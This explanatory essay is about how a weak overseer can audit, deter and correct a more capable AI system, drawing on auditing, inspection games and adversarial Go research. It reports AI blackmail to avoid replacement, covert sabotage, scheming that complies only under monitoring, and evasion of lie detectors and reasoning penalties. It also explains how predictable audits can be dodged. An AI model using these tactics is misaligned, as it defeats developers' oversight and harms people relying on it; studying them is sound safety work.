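In the safeguard experiments, the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law. It rose faster than it did for the other models, and the attackers eventually succeeded with all 159 harmful prompts. No prompt had a chance of success low enough to slow the rise in the average. Repeated review would work equally well if an overseer had at least a modest chance of recognising each fault.

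Establishing that is difficult because small chances are hard to measure. If a tester shows the overseer a planted fault 100 times and it misses every time, its chance of recognising that fault might be 1% or zero. Schaeffer and colleagues faced the same problem and fitted a smooth curve to the chances of success, including those too small to measure individually. On simulated data, this predicted the rate of improvement with roughly a tenth of the usual method's error. But such a curve assumes that the hardest cases follow the same pattern as the others, and a fault designed to be invisible might not.

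Adding a different reviewer often helps more than having the same one review again. In the example where a tenth of misdeeds are visible to the overseer, 60 more reviews by that overseer leave the chance of catching a single misdeed at 10%. If an overseer that recognises a different tenth did those 60 reviews instead, the chance would rise to 20%. The IAEA similarly divides its checks among methods for detecting containers that are almost empty, containers missing part of their material, and, with the most precise methods, containers missing only a little.

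### Many small harms and one irreversible act

Whether it is acceptable to miss the first few thousand bad actions depends on how much harm they do. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much. Only the system's average behavior matters, measured over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, they can correct it before it does serious damage.

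Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the latest data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that has the right aims, to grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T

Under this limit, a hundred times as many decisions may produce only ten times the shortfall, so the average harm per decision keeps falling. But the limit is useful only if ρ × k, the damage the system can do before anyone retrains it, is small compared with everything at stake.

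Christiano's argument that training can achieve this starts by assuming an accurate measure of how good each decision was, which a weak overseer doesn't have. If the overseer misses 95% of faults, training on its judgements would mostly reward those faults. Rare detection also delays correction. With an audit rate of 1% and a detection rate of 5%, the first catch comes after 2,000 bad actions on average.

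Even so, rare detection can prevent a lot of harm when each act does only a little. Suppose a system would carry out 6,000 thefts of $100 each if nobody stopped it, and a review has a 1-in-2,000 chance of catching each one. If the owner shuts the system down at the first catch, it will carry out about 1,900 thefts on average and take about $190,000. Without the review, it would take $600,000, so the review prevents more than two-thirds of the loss.

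If there is instead a single theft of $600,000, a review before the money leaves has a 0.05% chance of stopping it and saves $300 on average. A review after the money leaves saves nothing if nobody can recover it.

The PCAOB requires auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling. These may include any item that could by itself contain more error than the auditors can accept in the accounts. Similarly, an overseer could review every irreversible action by an AI system in advance, which would raise the audit rate for those actions to 100%. But an overseer that detects only 5% of harmful actions would still let 95% of them through. A weak overseer would do better to block any irreversible action it can't understand, if the people relying on the system can accept the delays.

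An irreversible act may need preparation, however, which can give the overseer more chances to detect it. If a system has to take 100 suspicious steps first, and the overseer reviews all of them with a 5% chance of recognising each, it has a 99.4% chance of noticing at least one. If each step has only a 1% chance of being reviewed, that falls to 4.9%. Both figures assume that the chances of recognising each step are independent and that the reviews happen before the irreversible act. If each step looks innocent on its own, the overseer may not notice anything suspicious until it is too late to intervene.

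Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small ones. AI systems could still make that world much worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people couldn't understand any of the pieces. Repeated checks don't help if each one has no chance of catching the system.

### Choosing what to review

Auditors rarely give every item the same chance of selection, because a mistake in a large payment usually matters more than one in a small payment. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor samples dollars instead of items. The auditor counts through the dollars in an account, selects one in every 300,000, and examines the item it belongs to. A payment of $500,000 is certain to be selected, while a payment of $1,000 has a one in 300 chance.

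The *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) shows how auditors estimate total error from such a sample. Suppose they find a $50,000 error in the $500,000 payment and a $100 error in the $1,000 payment. The larger payment was certain to be selected, so its error counts as $50,000. The smaller payment represents $300,000 of the account, and its error was 10% of the payment, so it counts as 10% of $300,000, or $30,000. The estimated total error is $80,000.

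This method needs a recorded amount for every item, and it works best for finding amounts that are too high. A $1 million debt recorded as $1,000 is only as likely to be selected as any other $1,000 item, and a debt missing from the accounts can't be selected at all. Auditors therefore also sample from other sources, such as payments made after the end of the year, which may reveal debts the accounts left out.

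Reviewers of AI systems seldom have anything as reliable as a recorded amount. They may know that an action moves money or deletes data, but the risk score is often another model's judgement. If that model rates a dangerous action as trivial, the reviewers will probably never see it. They can also miss an action because it isn't in the records they sample from, as happened when Anthropic's search agent overlooked the transcripts that contained a fourth security incident.

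A good risk score can still make a weak overseer far more effective. Suppose a system takes a million actions and the overseer can review 10,000. A monitor uses the risk score to flag 20,000 actions, including 80% of the bad ones. If the overseer reviews only flagged actions, it can review half of them, which raises the share of bad actions it reviews from 1% to 40%. If it still detects 5% of the bad actions it reviews, it would have a 95% chance of catching at least one after about 150 bad actions, instead of 6,000.

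The weakness of this plan is that the overseer reviews none of the 980,000 unflagged actions. It could reserve 1,000 reviews for a random sample of them.

| How the overseer uses 10,000 reviews | Bad actions needed for a 95% chance, if the monitor flags 80% of them | Bad actions needed, if it flags none of them |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| All on flagged actions | 150 | Never reaches 95% |
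| 9,000 on flagged actions, 1,000 at random on the rest | 165 | 59,000 |

Keeping back a tenth of the reviews does very little harm when the monitor works. When the monitor fails, those reviews are the only protection, though a weak one.

The random reviews also provide evidence about the transcripts nobody reviewed, whereas the number of faults in flagged transcripts isn't a reliable guide to the number in unflagged ones. GAO similarly warns auditors not to extend results from hand-picked items to the items they didn't examine. It recommends combining the two approaches, for example by examining every inventory item worth more than $10 million and a representative sample of the rest.

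### Following up false alarms

*Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* says auditors start from an "innocent until proven guilty" attitude, so a defective item is an unusual event and often triggers action. This approach suits a check that rarely raises false alarms, since a single false alarm could lead auditors to review all 500 records for no reason.

Each real catch can take much more work when real catches are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the system's million actions are bad and that the overseer wrongly reports 1% of the sound actions it reviews. In a random sample of 10,000 actions, it would catch half a bad action on average and raise about 100 false alarms. If each report takes two hours to investigate, the overseer's reports would require about 400 hours of investigation per real catch.

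Risk scores help here too. If the overseer instead reviews 10,000 flagged actions, about 400 will be bad. It will catch about 20 of those and raise about 96 false alarms, which reduces the time per catch to about 12 hours. The actual time would probably be longer, because sound actions that look suspicious to a monitor may also look suspicious to the overseer.

The PCAOB treats false alarms mainly as an efficiency problem, because an auditor who wrongly suspects an account will do more work and ordinarily reach the right conclusion. When an AI system is more capable than its overseer, more work may not settle whether a suspicion is correct, just as a weaker player may study a strange AlphaGo move and still not know whether it is a mistake.

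The overseer can reduce false alarms by reporting only what it is more confident about, but it will then miss more bad actions. The IAEA generally sets its false-alarm probability low, such as at 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. Suppose a stricter standard cut the AI overseer's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% and its detection rate from 5% to 2%. The random sample would then produce about 50 false alarms for each real catch, instead of 200. But the system could take about 15,000 bad actions, instead of 6,000, before the chance of catching at least one reached 95%.

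## When a small chance of being caught deters

A rare catch can be useful even if it comes too late to prevent harm, because the prospect of being caught may deter a system from misbehaving. Economists have long studied this effect in crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, treats offenders as people who compare the likely results of an offence with those of their alternatives.

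Suppose an offence brings a gain G if it succeeds and a loss L if somebody catches the offender, which happens with probability p. If the offender cares only about the average result, the offence pays when

(1 - p)G > pL

At p = 3.5%, the loss has to be about 28 times the gain to deter. An offender who carried on until the first catch would succeed about 28 times on average before it, so the loss has to cancel all of those gains. (In Becker's own version, a convicted offender keeps the gain and pays a fine out of it, so the fine has to be about 29 times the gain.)

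| Chance of being caught | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 3.5% | 28 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 |

The last row is the chance of catching a single bad action with an audit rate of 1% and a detection rate of 5%.

False alarms weaken deterrence, because a system has less reason to behave well if it can receive the same penalty anyway. If the overseer catches misbehaviour 3.5% of the time but wrongly accuses a well-behaved system 1% of the time, misbehaving raises the chance of a penalty by only 2.5 percentage points, and the loss has to be about 39 times the gain to deter it. If the overseer accuses good and bad behaviour equally often, no penalty deters.

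### Certainty and severity

By this formula, a heavier penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. This would suit a weak overseer that may be unable to catch more misdeeds but could threaten worse consequences. Relying on heavier penalties can also save money, since catching offenders takes police and courts. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to let the chance of conviction fall almost to zero and make the punishment correspondingly severe.

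Judges' experience, however, suggested that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker points out that this would follow if offenders liked risk, since a small chance of a heavy penalty would then deter them less than a large chance of a light one. For offenders who dislike risk, severity would matter more.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared frequent, mild audits with rare, severe ones while training small language models to earn high marks from an automated scorer. Each audit replaced the scorer's mark with a more reliable one and penalized the answer if its original mark was inflated. With the average penalty held constant, auditing 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the model's win rate in quality comparisons by about 4 percentage points. Rare, severe audits were barely better than none. But this training adjusts a model after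 it has received penalties, so the result is only weak evidence about a model that reasons in advance about the penalty for being caught.

### A game between overseer and system

Becker's condition treats the chance of detection as given. In practice, an overseer decides when to inspect, and a system may decide when to misbehave with that in mind. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and reports applications in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

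In the example below, the overseer loses 1 each time it inspects, and an inspection always stops misbehaviour. If the system misbehaves and isn't inspected, the overseer loses 20 and the system gains 1. If the system is caught, it loses 9.

| | System behaves | System misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer inspects | Overseer -1, system 0 | Overseer -1, system -9 |
| Overseer does not inspect | Overseer 0, system 0 | Overseer -20, system +1 |

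If the overseer always inspects, the system will behave and the inspections will waste money. If the overseer therefore stops inspecting, the system will misbehave, which makes inspection worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

The system is indifferent between behaving and misbehaving when the overseer inspects 10% of the time, because (0.9 × 1) - (0.1 × 9) = 0. The overseer is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the system misbehaves 5% of the time, because the expected loss without an inspection, 0.05 × 20 = 1, equals the loss from inspecting. The overseer's average loss is then 1.

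A heavier penalty for being caught doesn't reduce misbehaviour in this game. If the penalty were 19 instead of 9, the overseer would inspect only 5% of the time, and the system would still misbehave 5% of the time.

The overseer does much better by committing in advance to an inspection rate. Suppose it announces that it will inspect 11% of the time and cannot back out. The system would then lose 0.1 on average by misbehaving, so it behaves, and the overseer's average loss falls from 1 to 0.11. The commitment has to be binding because, once the system behaves, every inspection looks wasteful. The rate also has to be high enough, because at 9% the system would gain on average by always misbehaving.

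*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies a version in which the overseer also chooses how severe the punishment is, and harsher punishment does more harm to the overseer itself. In its example, a hospital checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason, and harsh penalties could create a fearful workplace and lower productivity. The overseer again commits first, which gives it a better result than any outcome where both sides choose at once. Committing first also means the audit rule can be public and still work, like a good cipher's algorithm.

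A weak overseer's inspections often miss misbehaviour. If an inspection has a 50% chance of detecting it, the overseer in the example has to inspect at least 20% of the time. If the chance is only 5%, even inspecting everything gives the overseer a 5% chance of catching it, so the loss would have to be more than 19, rather than 9, to deter misbehaviour.

### Why inspections should be unpredictable

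An overseer with a limited number of inspections also has to keep the system from knowing when they have run out. Suppose the overseer can inspect on one day out of ten, and the system can misbehave once, again gaining 1 if it isn't caught and losing 9 if it is. If the system can't observe the inspection, the overseer can choose the day at random, and the system gains nothing on average by misbehaving. If the system can observe the inspection, it can wait until afterwards and misbehave safely. Under the formula for such cases in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the system still gains 0.47 on average against the overseer's best schedule.

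Commitment doesn't fully solve this problem, because the inspected party in von Stengel's model behaves only while inspections remain. An overseer can avoid running out by setting no fixed total and deciding at random, separately for each action, whether to inspect it. Under von Stengel's assumptions, the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which helps a weak overseer because it can follow the schedule without knowing what it has missed.

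A system can also learn from a predictable rule how to avoid inspection. Wang, Du and colleagues saw an early sign of this when they audited only answers above a fixed threshold of suspicion. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below it. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies models that report which factors influenced their answers. A simulated rational agent leaves factors out if the chance of an audit depends on what it reports. Guaranteeing a minimum chance of audit, whatever the agent reports, makes it truthful again. Real language models shifted in the same direction, though the evidence for them is weaker.

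### Plans with many steps

A plan that needs many undetected steps is much easier to deter than a single act. If each step has an independent 3.5% chance of being caught, and one catch ends the plan, the chance of finishing n steps is 0.965^n.

| Steps in the plan | Chance of finishing | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 28 |
| 10 | 70% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 49% | 0.96 |
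| 100 | 2.8% | 0.03 |

The overseer would need to threaten a loss of 28 times the AI's gain to deter a one-step plan, but a loss of 3% of the gain could deter a plan of 100 steps.

This applies to plans that bring a reward only at the end, such as stealing enough nuclear material for a bomb. If each step brings its own reward, a system can gain from the early steps even if it never finishes. Deterrence also weakens as a plan advances. A system that has got through 95 of the 100 steps has an 84% chance of completing the last five, and it would stop there only if the loss from being caught were about five times the gain from finishing.

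These figures don't hold if all the steps exploit the same blind spot, and a more capable system may find a plan with fewer steps.

### Does an AI system weigh consequences?

Becker assumes that offenders consider consequences. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this assumption with twelve language models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers varied how firmly they worded the rule and what they told the models about enforcement.

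The fine did affect whether some models obeyed. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded rule when the prompt mentioned no penalty. It obeyed 34% of the time when the prompt described an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, and always obeyed when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Other models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, followed the firmly worded rule at least 90% of the time whatever the penalty.

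A weak penalty can therefore be worse than none, because it can make a forbidden act seem permissible to anyone willing to accept the penalty. However, the company would have paid the fine, so the experiment shows that some models weigh consequences for the people they work for, not that they fear consequences for themselves.

A system that ignores consequences can't be deterred. But it also has no reason to wait for a safe moment or hide what it does, so ordinary detection is more likely to catch it. A system that could carry out a long, concealed plan is more likely to weigh the risk of being caught.

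### Does it have anything to lose?

An AI system's developer can retrain it, replace it or take away its access. Although the system has no salary or liberty to lose, these are losses if it has aims that it could otherwise keep pursuing.

Some models act as if replacement matters. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models with access to a fictional company's email discovered that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs even when the replacement had the same goals and nobody had given the model a goal. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation and how much from faulty reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the setup.

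Deterrence can also fail in this scenario, because the threat of shutdown can deter a model only if good behaviour would prevent the shutdown. A model that expects to be shut down that afternoon has little more to lose if someone catches it blackmailing an executive.

The penalties a developer can impose are also limited. If shutdown is the worst of them, a 3.5% chance of it deters only misdeeds worth less than about 3.6% of what the system expects from continued operation. That might discourage cutting corners on a routine task, but it would not deter a system that could permanently escape its developer's control and valued doing so highly.

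### Does it know the odds, and will anyone act?

Deterrence depends on the system's estimate of its chance of being caught. If the true chance is 3.5% but the system estimates 20%, a loss of four times the gain is enough to deter it. If it estimates 0.1%, the loss has to be 999 times the gain. A system more capable than its overseer may also know which misdeeds the overseer tends to miss. Deterrence then depends on the system's estimate for the particular act it is considering.

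An overseer can raise the actual chance of catching misbehavior without getting better at detection by planting false opportunities to misbehave. Because it sets these up itself, it can make sure it notices when the system acts on one. If one apparent opportunity in ten is planted, the overall chance of a catch rises from 3.5% to about 13%, and the loss needed to deter the system falls from 28 times the gain to about 7 times. This works only if the system can't tell planted opportunities from real ones.

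The developer must also be willing to act on a catch. If it acts on only half of them, a 3.5% chance of detection becomes a 1.75% chance of any penalty, and the loss has to be 56 times the gain. A developer may well hesitate to withdraw a profitable system over one incident, especially if the evidence is disputed. A binding rule adopted in advance would help, for the same reason commitment helps in the inspection game.

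Visible enforcement may affect both how likely a system thinks it is to be caught and whether it expects anyone to act. When Okamoto and colleagues told models that another company had been fined, compliance under weak enforcement rose from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance by less, and the drop was statistically significant for only two models. A developer that publicised its rare catches might therefore deter more misbehaviour than the catch rate alone would suggest, although news of a peer's fine may also raise compliance by indicating what behaviour is normal.

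### Behaviour under observation

If detection deters AI systems, they should behave better when they think someone is watching. In one version of its blackmail experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real situation. Across 500 runs, the model concluded that it was in a test 64.8% of the time and in a real situation 21.4% of the time. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs it called a test and 55.1% of those it called real.

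The difference is large, but Anthropic did not assign the beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to call a scenario real in some runs could also have made it more willing to blackmail. The model's stated conclusion also may not have matched what drove its behaviour.

Later evidence is mixed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They also tested a new scenario in which models could sabotage an AI experiment that the models had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. These included 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be in a test and 4 of the other 8, so suspicion of a test had no clear effect.

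*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar disagreement. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that openly recognising a test had little effect on how several open-weight models behaved, but Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In *SchemeArena* (2026), which tested older models, monitoring did little to reduce misbehaviour and sometimes increased it. Telling a model that it is being monitored can also change behaviour unrelated to misconduct. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), Covas and Hidalgo Toledo found that it made GPT-5.2's vocabulary in debates somewhat more varied.

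The clearest recent deterrent effect comes from a model trained for the purpose. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained Kimi K2.6 to value helping as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to understand how oversight works. They didn't show it examples of behaving differently when unwatched. They then trained it in three settings where a company policy conflicted with helping the user, such as a rule to sell everyone an expensive plan. A file in each setting showed whether anyone was monitoring the session.

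Every session in this further training was monitored, and the reward favoured following the policy. Before the training, the model's compliance was between 1 and 18 percentage points higher in monitored sessions than in unmonitored ones, depending on the setting. Afterwards, the average gap was between 43 and 95 points. A comparison model without the implanted values showed no such gap in two of the three settings after the same training. It showed a partial gap in the third, but this did not come from reasoning about oversight.

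The model's written reasoning resembles Becker's calculation. In one sales session before the further training, this reasoning weighed the harm of overcharging a charity against the risk that a reviewer would have the model withdrawn, which would prevent it from helping future customers.

The researchers chose the implanted values because they expected them to produce this kind of behaviour, and the three settings were similar. The effect did not carry over to separate tests of self-preservation, and it did not appear in one of the other model families they tried. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to behave this way, but it does not show how often ordinary training produces this behaviour.

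### Deterrence or concealment

If a system behaves better under observation, that could mean oversight is deterring it, or that it is concealing what it does the rest of the time. Mitrani Hadida's model fits both descriptions, because the risk of withdrawal made it follow the policy when someone was watching, which hid its unobserved behaviour from its reviewers.

Suppose a system carries out 1,000 tasks, and the overseer reviews 100 of them and would catch any misbehaviour in them. If the system can tell which tasks are under review, it can behave on those and misbehave on the other 900. The overseer will find no misbehaviour, which would normally put an upper limit of about 3% on the rate of misbehaviour, but the true rate is 90%.

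If the system can't tell which tasks the overseer will review, it faces a 10% chance of being caught each time it misbehaves. If it loses more than nine times as much when caught as it gains when not caught, it has reason to behave on all 1,000 tasks.

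## What happens after a flaw is found

The value of a rare win depends heavily on how many other faults fixing the flaw also removes. A reviewer who finds 35 of 1,000 faults has dealt with 3.5% of them. If each find let the developer remove ten more faults of the same kind, the total would be 385, or 38.5%.

Go is a good test because the cyclic attack on KataGo is public and people understand it well enough to teach novices how to avoid it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. The researchers expected Go to be an easy case, since the program already played far better than any human and an attacker could only make legal moves.

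### Training on the known attack

According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the cyclic attack had no simple fix by hand, unlike the passing trick, so KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed the program's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from handwritten positions based on the attack. Go players online found other dangerous rings, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added them.

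The defense worked against the original adversary. A network from May 2023 beat that adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without using search, and Tseng and colleagues report that the defended program eventually stopped losing to it.

The adversary then practised against the repaired program, as a real attacker would. This retraining took 8% of the computing used for the defence and raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%. The adversary still won by capturing a ring, using a slight variant of its old strategy.

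Repairs and attacks continued to alternate. One retrained adversary won 65% of its games against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from that attack to KataGo's training. The researchers then retrained the adversary again, and the new version, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.

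To look for unrelated weaknesses, the team also trained another adversary, starting from an early version of the original saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary found what the researchers call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed dead. The adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computing as KataGo. In most games, the same arrangement of stones is harmless and the repetition rule makes no difference, which may be why KataGo had learned to ignore the rule there.

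### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Handwritten positions cover only attacks that somebody has already found, so the second defence automated the search for new ones. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. When KataGo was being trained, it played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary, and it played the rest against itself to preserve its skill at ordinary Go.

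With a modest amount of search, the final version lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. A developer who had stopped testing there would have had encouraging results.

The researchers instead started again from the early version and trained a new adversary that had never played against any of the intermediate versions of KataGo. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, although its training took less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program. The last adversary in the original series, retrained against the finished program, won 42% of its games even at 65,536 visits.

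All of these adversaries still captured rings. The rings differed in size, position and the stones they enclosed, but a person would find them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo apparently learned each variation as a separate problem. One likely reason is that there are so many variations. A ring can be loosely or tightly connected, and may or may not be racing to capture another group. Self-play rarely produces any of them, and an adversary doesn't explore them much either, because once one kind of ring wins, finding another gains it nothing. Each round of training may therefore cover only one or two variations.

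### Changing the network

The programs known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack all used, or probably used, convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local test that fails on a large ring. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. After 563 GPU-days of self-play, the new program played at about the level of the top humans when it used 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

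The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. A retrained adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Since this program doesn't use convolution, convolution can't be the underlying cause. The researchers suspect self-play, in which a program only plays opponents that play as it does, but they say the weakness might also come from deep learning in general.

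Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a hybrid of the two network types. In *ResTNet*, they trained the hybrid and an ordinary convolutional network on a million games between strong amateurs. They then set up 24 positions that already contained a ring and had the original adversary play each one 30 times. The adversary won 70.4% of the games against the ordinary network and 23.9% against the hybrid. In a later version of the work, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues report that the hybrid also played better Go in general, winning 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the ordinary network.

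Those results are for the original adversary, which Wu's training had also defeated. An adversary retrained against the hybrid might do much better. Self-play may not fully explain the flaw either, because the ordinary network in this experiment had learned from human games and still lost most of the time. Rings are rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples may matter more than their source.

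KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. Its *Extra Networks* page mentions fixes for particular blind spots continuing through 2025, and its main training run had moved to transformer networks by September 2026. Nobody appears to have published an attack on the newest networks, so how well they would resist one is unknown.

### What the defences achieved

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat, especially when it had time to search.

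| Program | Adversary's win rate with less search | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo of December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the fresh adversary | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's less technical account. In the last row, the adversary stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, when it was still winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The original adversary, once it could beat undefended KataGo at low visits, soon beat it at high visits too. A defender with enough compute for deep search has gained real protection, but the attacks still worked at lower settings, where the program was already superhuman.

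Training KataGo to withstand known attacks also took much less computing than finding them, which took 18 times as much over the nine rounds. New and varied attacks were therefore the scarce resource, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection might eventually protect a Go program fully. They suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, or training against a varied population of opponents. Another option is to keep updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it, so that the attacker no longer has the advantage of a fixed target.

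Even if an overseer rarely wins, each flaw it finds can lead to an effective repair that takes little effort. But a handful of these flaws may cover only a small part of the class they belong to.

### Penalising the evidence

KataGo's repairs were narrow but real, because it learned from the final score and had no way to make a lost game look like a win. A language model often learns from a judge's assessment of its answers. If the judge penalises the misbehaviour it detects, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by becoming harder to catch.

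Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes contains a plan to cheat the automatic scoring used in training. A developer who finds such a plan might penalise it, but *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that doing so encourages models to obscure their reasoning. The penalty applies to the written plan, while successful cheating still earns a high score. Training can then remove the plan from view without stopping the cheating, and the overseer loses one of its few ways to see the problem.

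Something similar can happen with detectors that read a model's internal activity. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work in which models directly rewarded for lower detector scores learned to evade the detectors while keeping the unwanted behaviour. In other work, the evasion went away if training kept the model close enough to its original behaviour.

### Training with a lie detector

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, have studied a less direct method, in which a lie detector decides only which answers an expert reviews. The developer first trains the detector on the model's internal activity, using answers already labelled as truthful or deceptive, then runs it on pairs of answers to the same question, one true and one false. A trusted expert judges any answer the detector flags, and a cheaper reviewer, who is easily fooled, judges the rest. The model then trains on these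 judgements.

The experiments simulate both reviewers with fixed scores. An undetected lie scores 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie -1. The chance that the training data records the lie as the better answer is

e^(lie's score) / (e^(lie's score) + e^(truth's score))

An undetected lie therefore wins about 73% of its pairs, and a detected one 12%. If the detector notices a share d of the lies, lies win 0.73(1 - d) + 0.12d of the pairs on average, which is below half only when d is more than about 38%. With a detection rate of 5%, lies would win about 70% of the time, so the training would teach the model to lie even though the expert handled every detected lie correctly.

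A higher detection rate isn't always enough either. If the model can learn which lies the detector misses, it can tell only those, and each scores better than the truth.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, saw both outcomes. The trained model lied in over 85% of its answers in some conditions and in under 25% in others. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the same study, a high detection rate and a strong penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour both helped. Training on fixed pairs of answers also helped, because a model that sees only one pair for each question has less chance to discover that undetected lies score best than a model that tries out many answers of its own.

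The 2026 study repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the detector to catch 99% of the lies in the training data. After training, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, and 14% from the largest. Lies were easier to tell from truth in the larger models' internal activity. The trend is encouraging because larger models might have been expected to be better at exploiting the detector's gaps.

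But 14% is high for a detector that misses 1% of lies. If the trained model's lies had been as easy to detect as those in the training data, undetected lies could have made up at most 1% of its answers. Training may have favoured the kinds of lie that the detector missed. The detector may also have worked worse on the model's own answers, since it was trained on answers written by people and other models.

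Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a developer could get about the same result without the expert by rejecting every flagged answer. This works only while false alarms are uncommon. At a 90% detection rate, a detector trained on the same kind of data flagged 0.3% of one Llama model's honest answers, while detectors trained on two other datasets of lies and truths flagged 3.7% and 14%. For a Qwen model, switching to the other training datasets raised the rate from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%.

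*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the specially trained detectors barely beat models simply prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often did better. Like KataGo with its rings, the detectors had learned their training examples better than the wider class of lies those examples came from.

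All of this happened under conditions that favoured the overseer. The FAR.AI detectors caught at least 60% of the lies in the training data, and anyone who read the whole conversation could have identified each lie.

### When training removes the behaviour

Training on a discovered flaw is more likely to remove the behaviour when the penalty depends on the harmful result. Suppose a reviewer discovers that an AI-written payroll program underpays some employees, and that a comment in the code describes the underpayment. If the developer penalises such comments, the system only has to stop writing them. If the developer instead compares the program's payments with correct ones for many new sets of employees, the system can pass reliably only by writing a program that pays people properly, at least in the kinds of case the developer checks.

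A weak overseer often can't run the second kind of check, because it doesn't know the correct result. It may have noticed the fault only because of the comment. Then the comment is more useful as evidence than as a training target, and penalising it could hide the next fault from the overseer.

The effect of a penalty also depends on how much the system gains from misbehaving. If underpaying employees makes the program look cheaper and the system is rewarded for low costs, each penalty has to counteract an ongoing incentive to underpay. Removing that incentive may prevent more underpayment than penalising the few cases that somebody notices.

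### Keeping some finds out of training

The new Go adversary was a revealing test because it had played no part in KataGo's training. A developer can get some of the same benefit with less effort by holding back some of the faults the overseer finds. With 20 confirmed faults of one kind, for example, it could train the system on 15 and test it on the other five. If the system still fails on those five, the repair was too narrow.

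Passing a held-out test is weaker evidence than failing one. At 95% confidence, a system that passes five such tests could still fail on as many as 45% of similar cases, since 1 - 0.05^(1/5) is 0.45. With ten tests the limit falls to 26%. An overseer with few finds therefore has a difficult choice, because each one it keeps for testing is one fewer to learn from.

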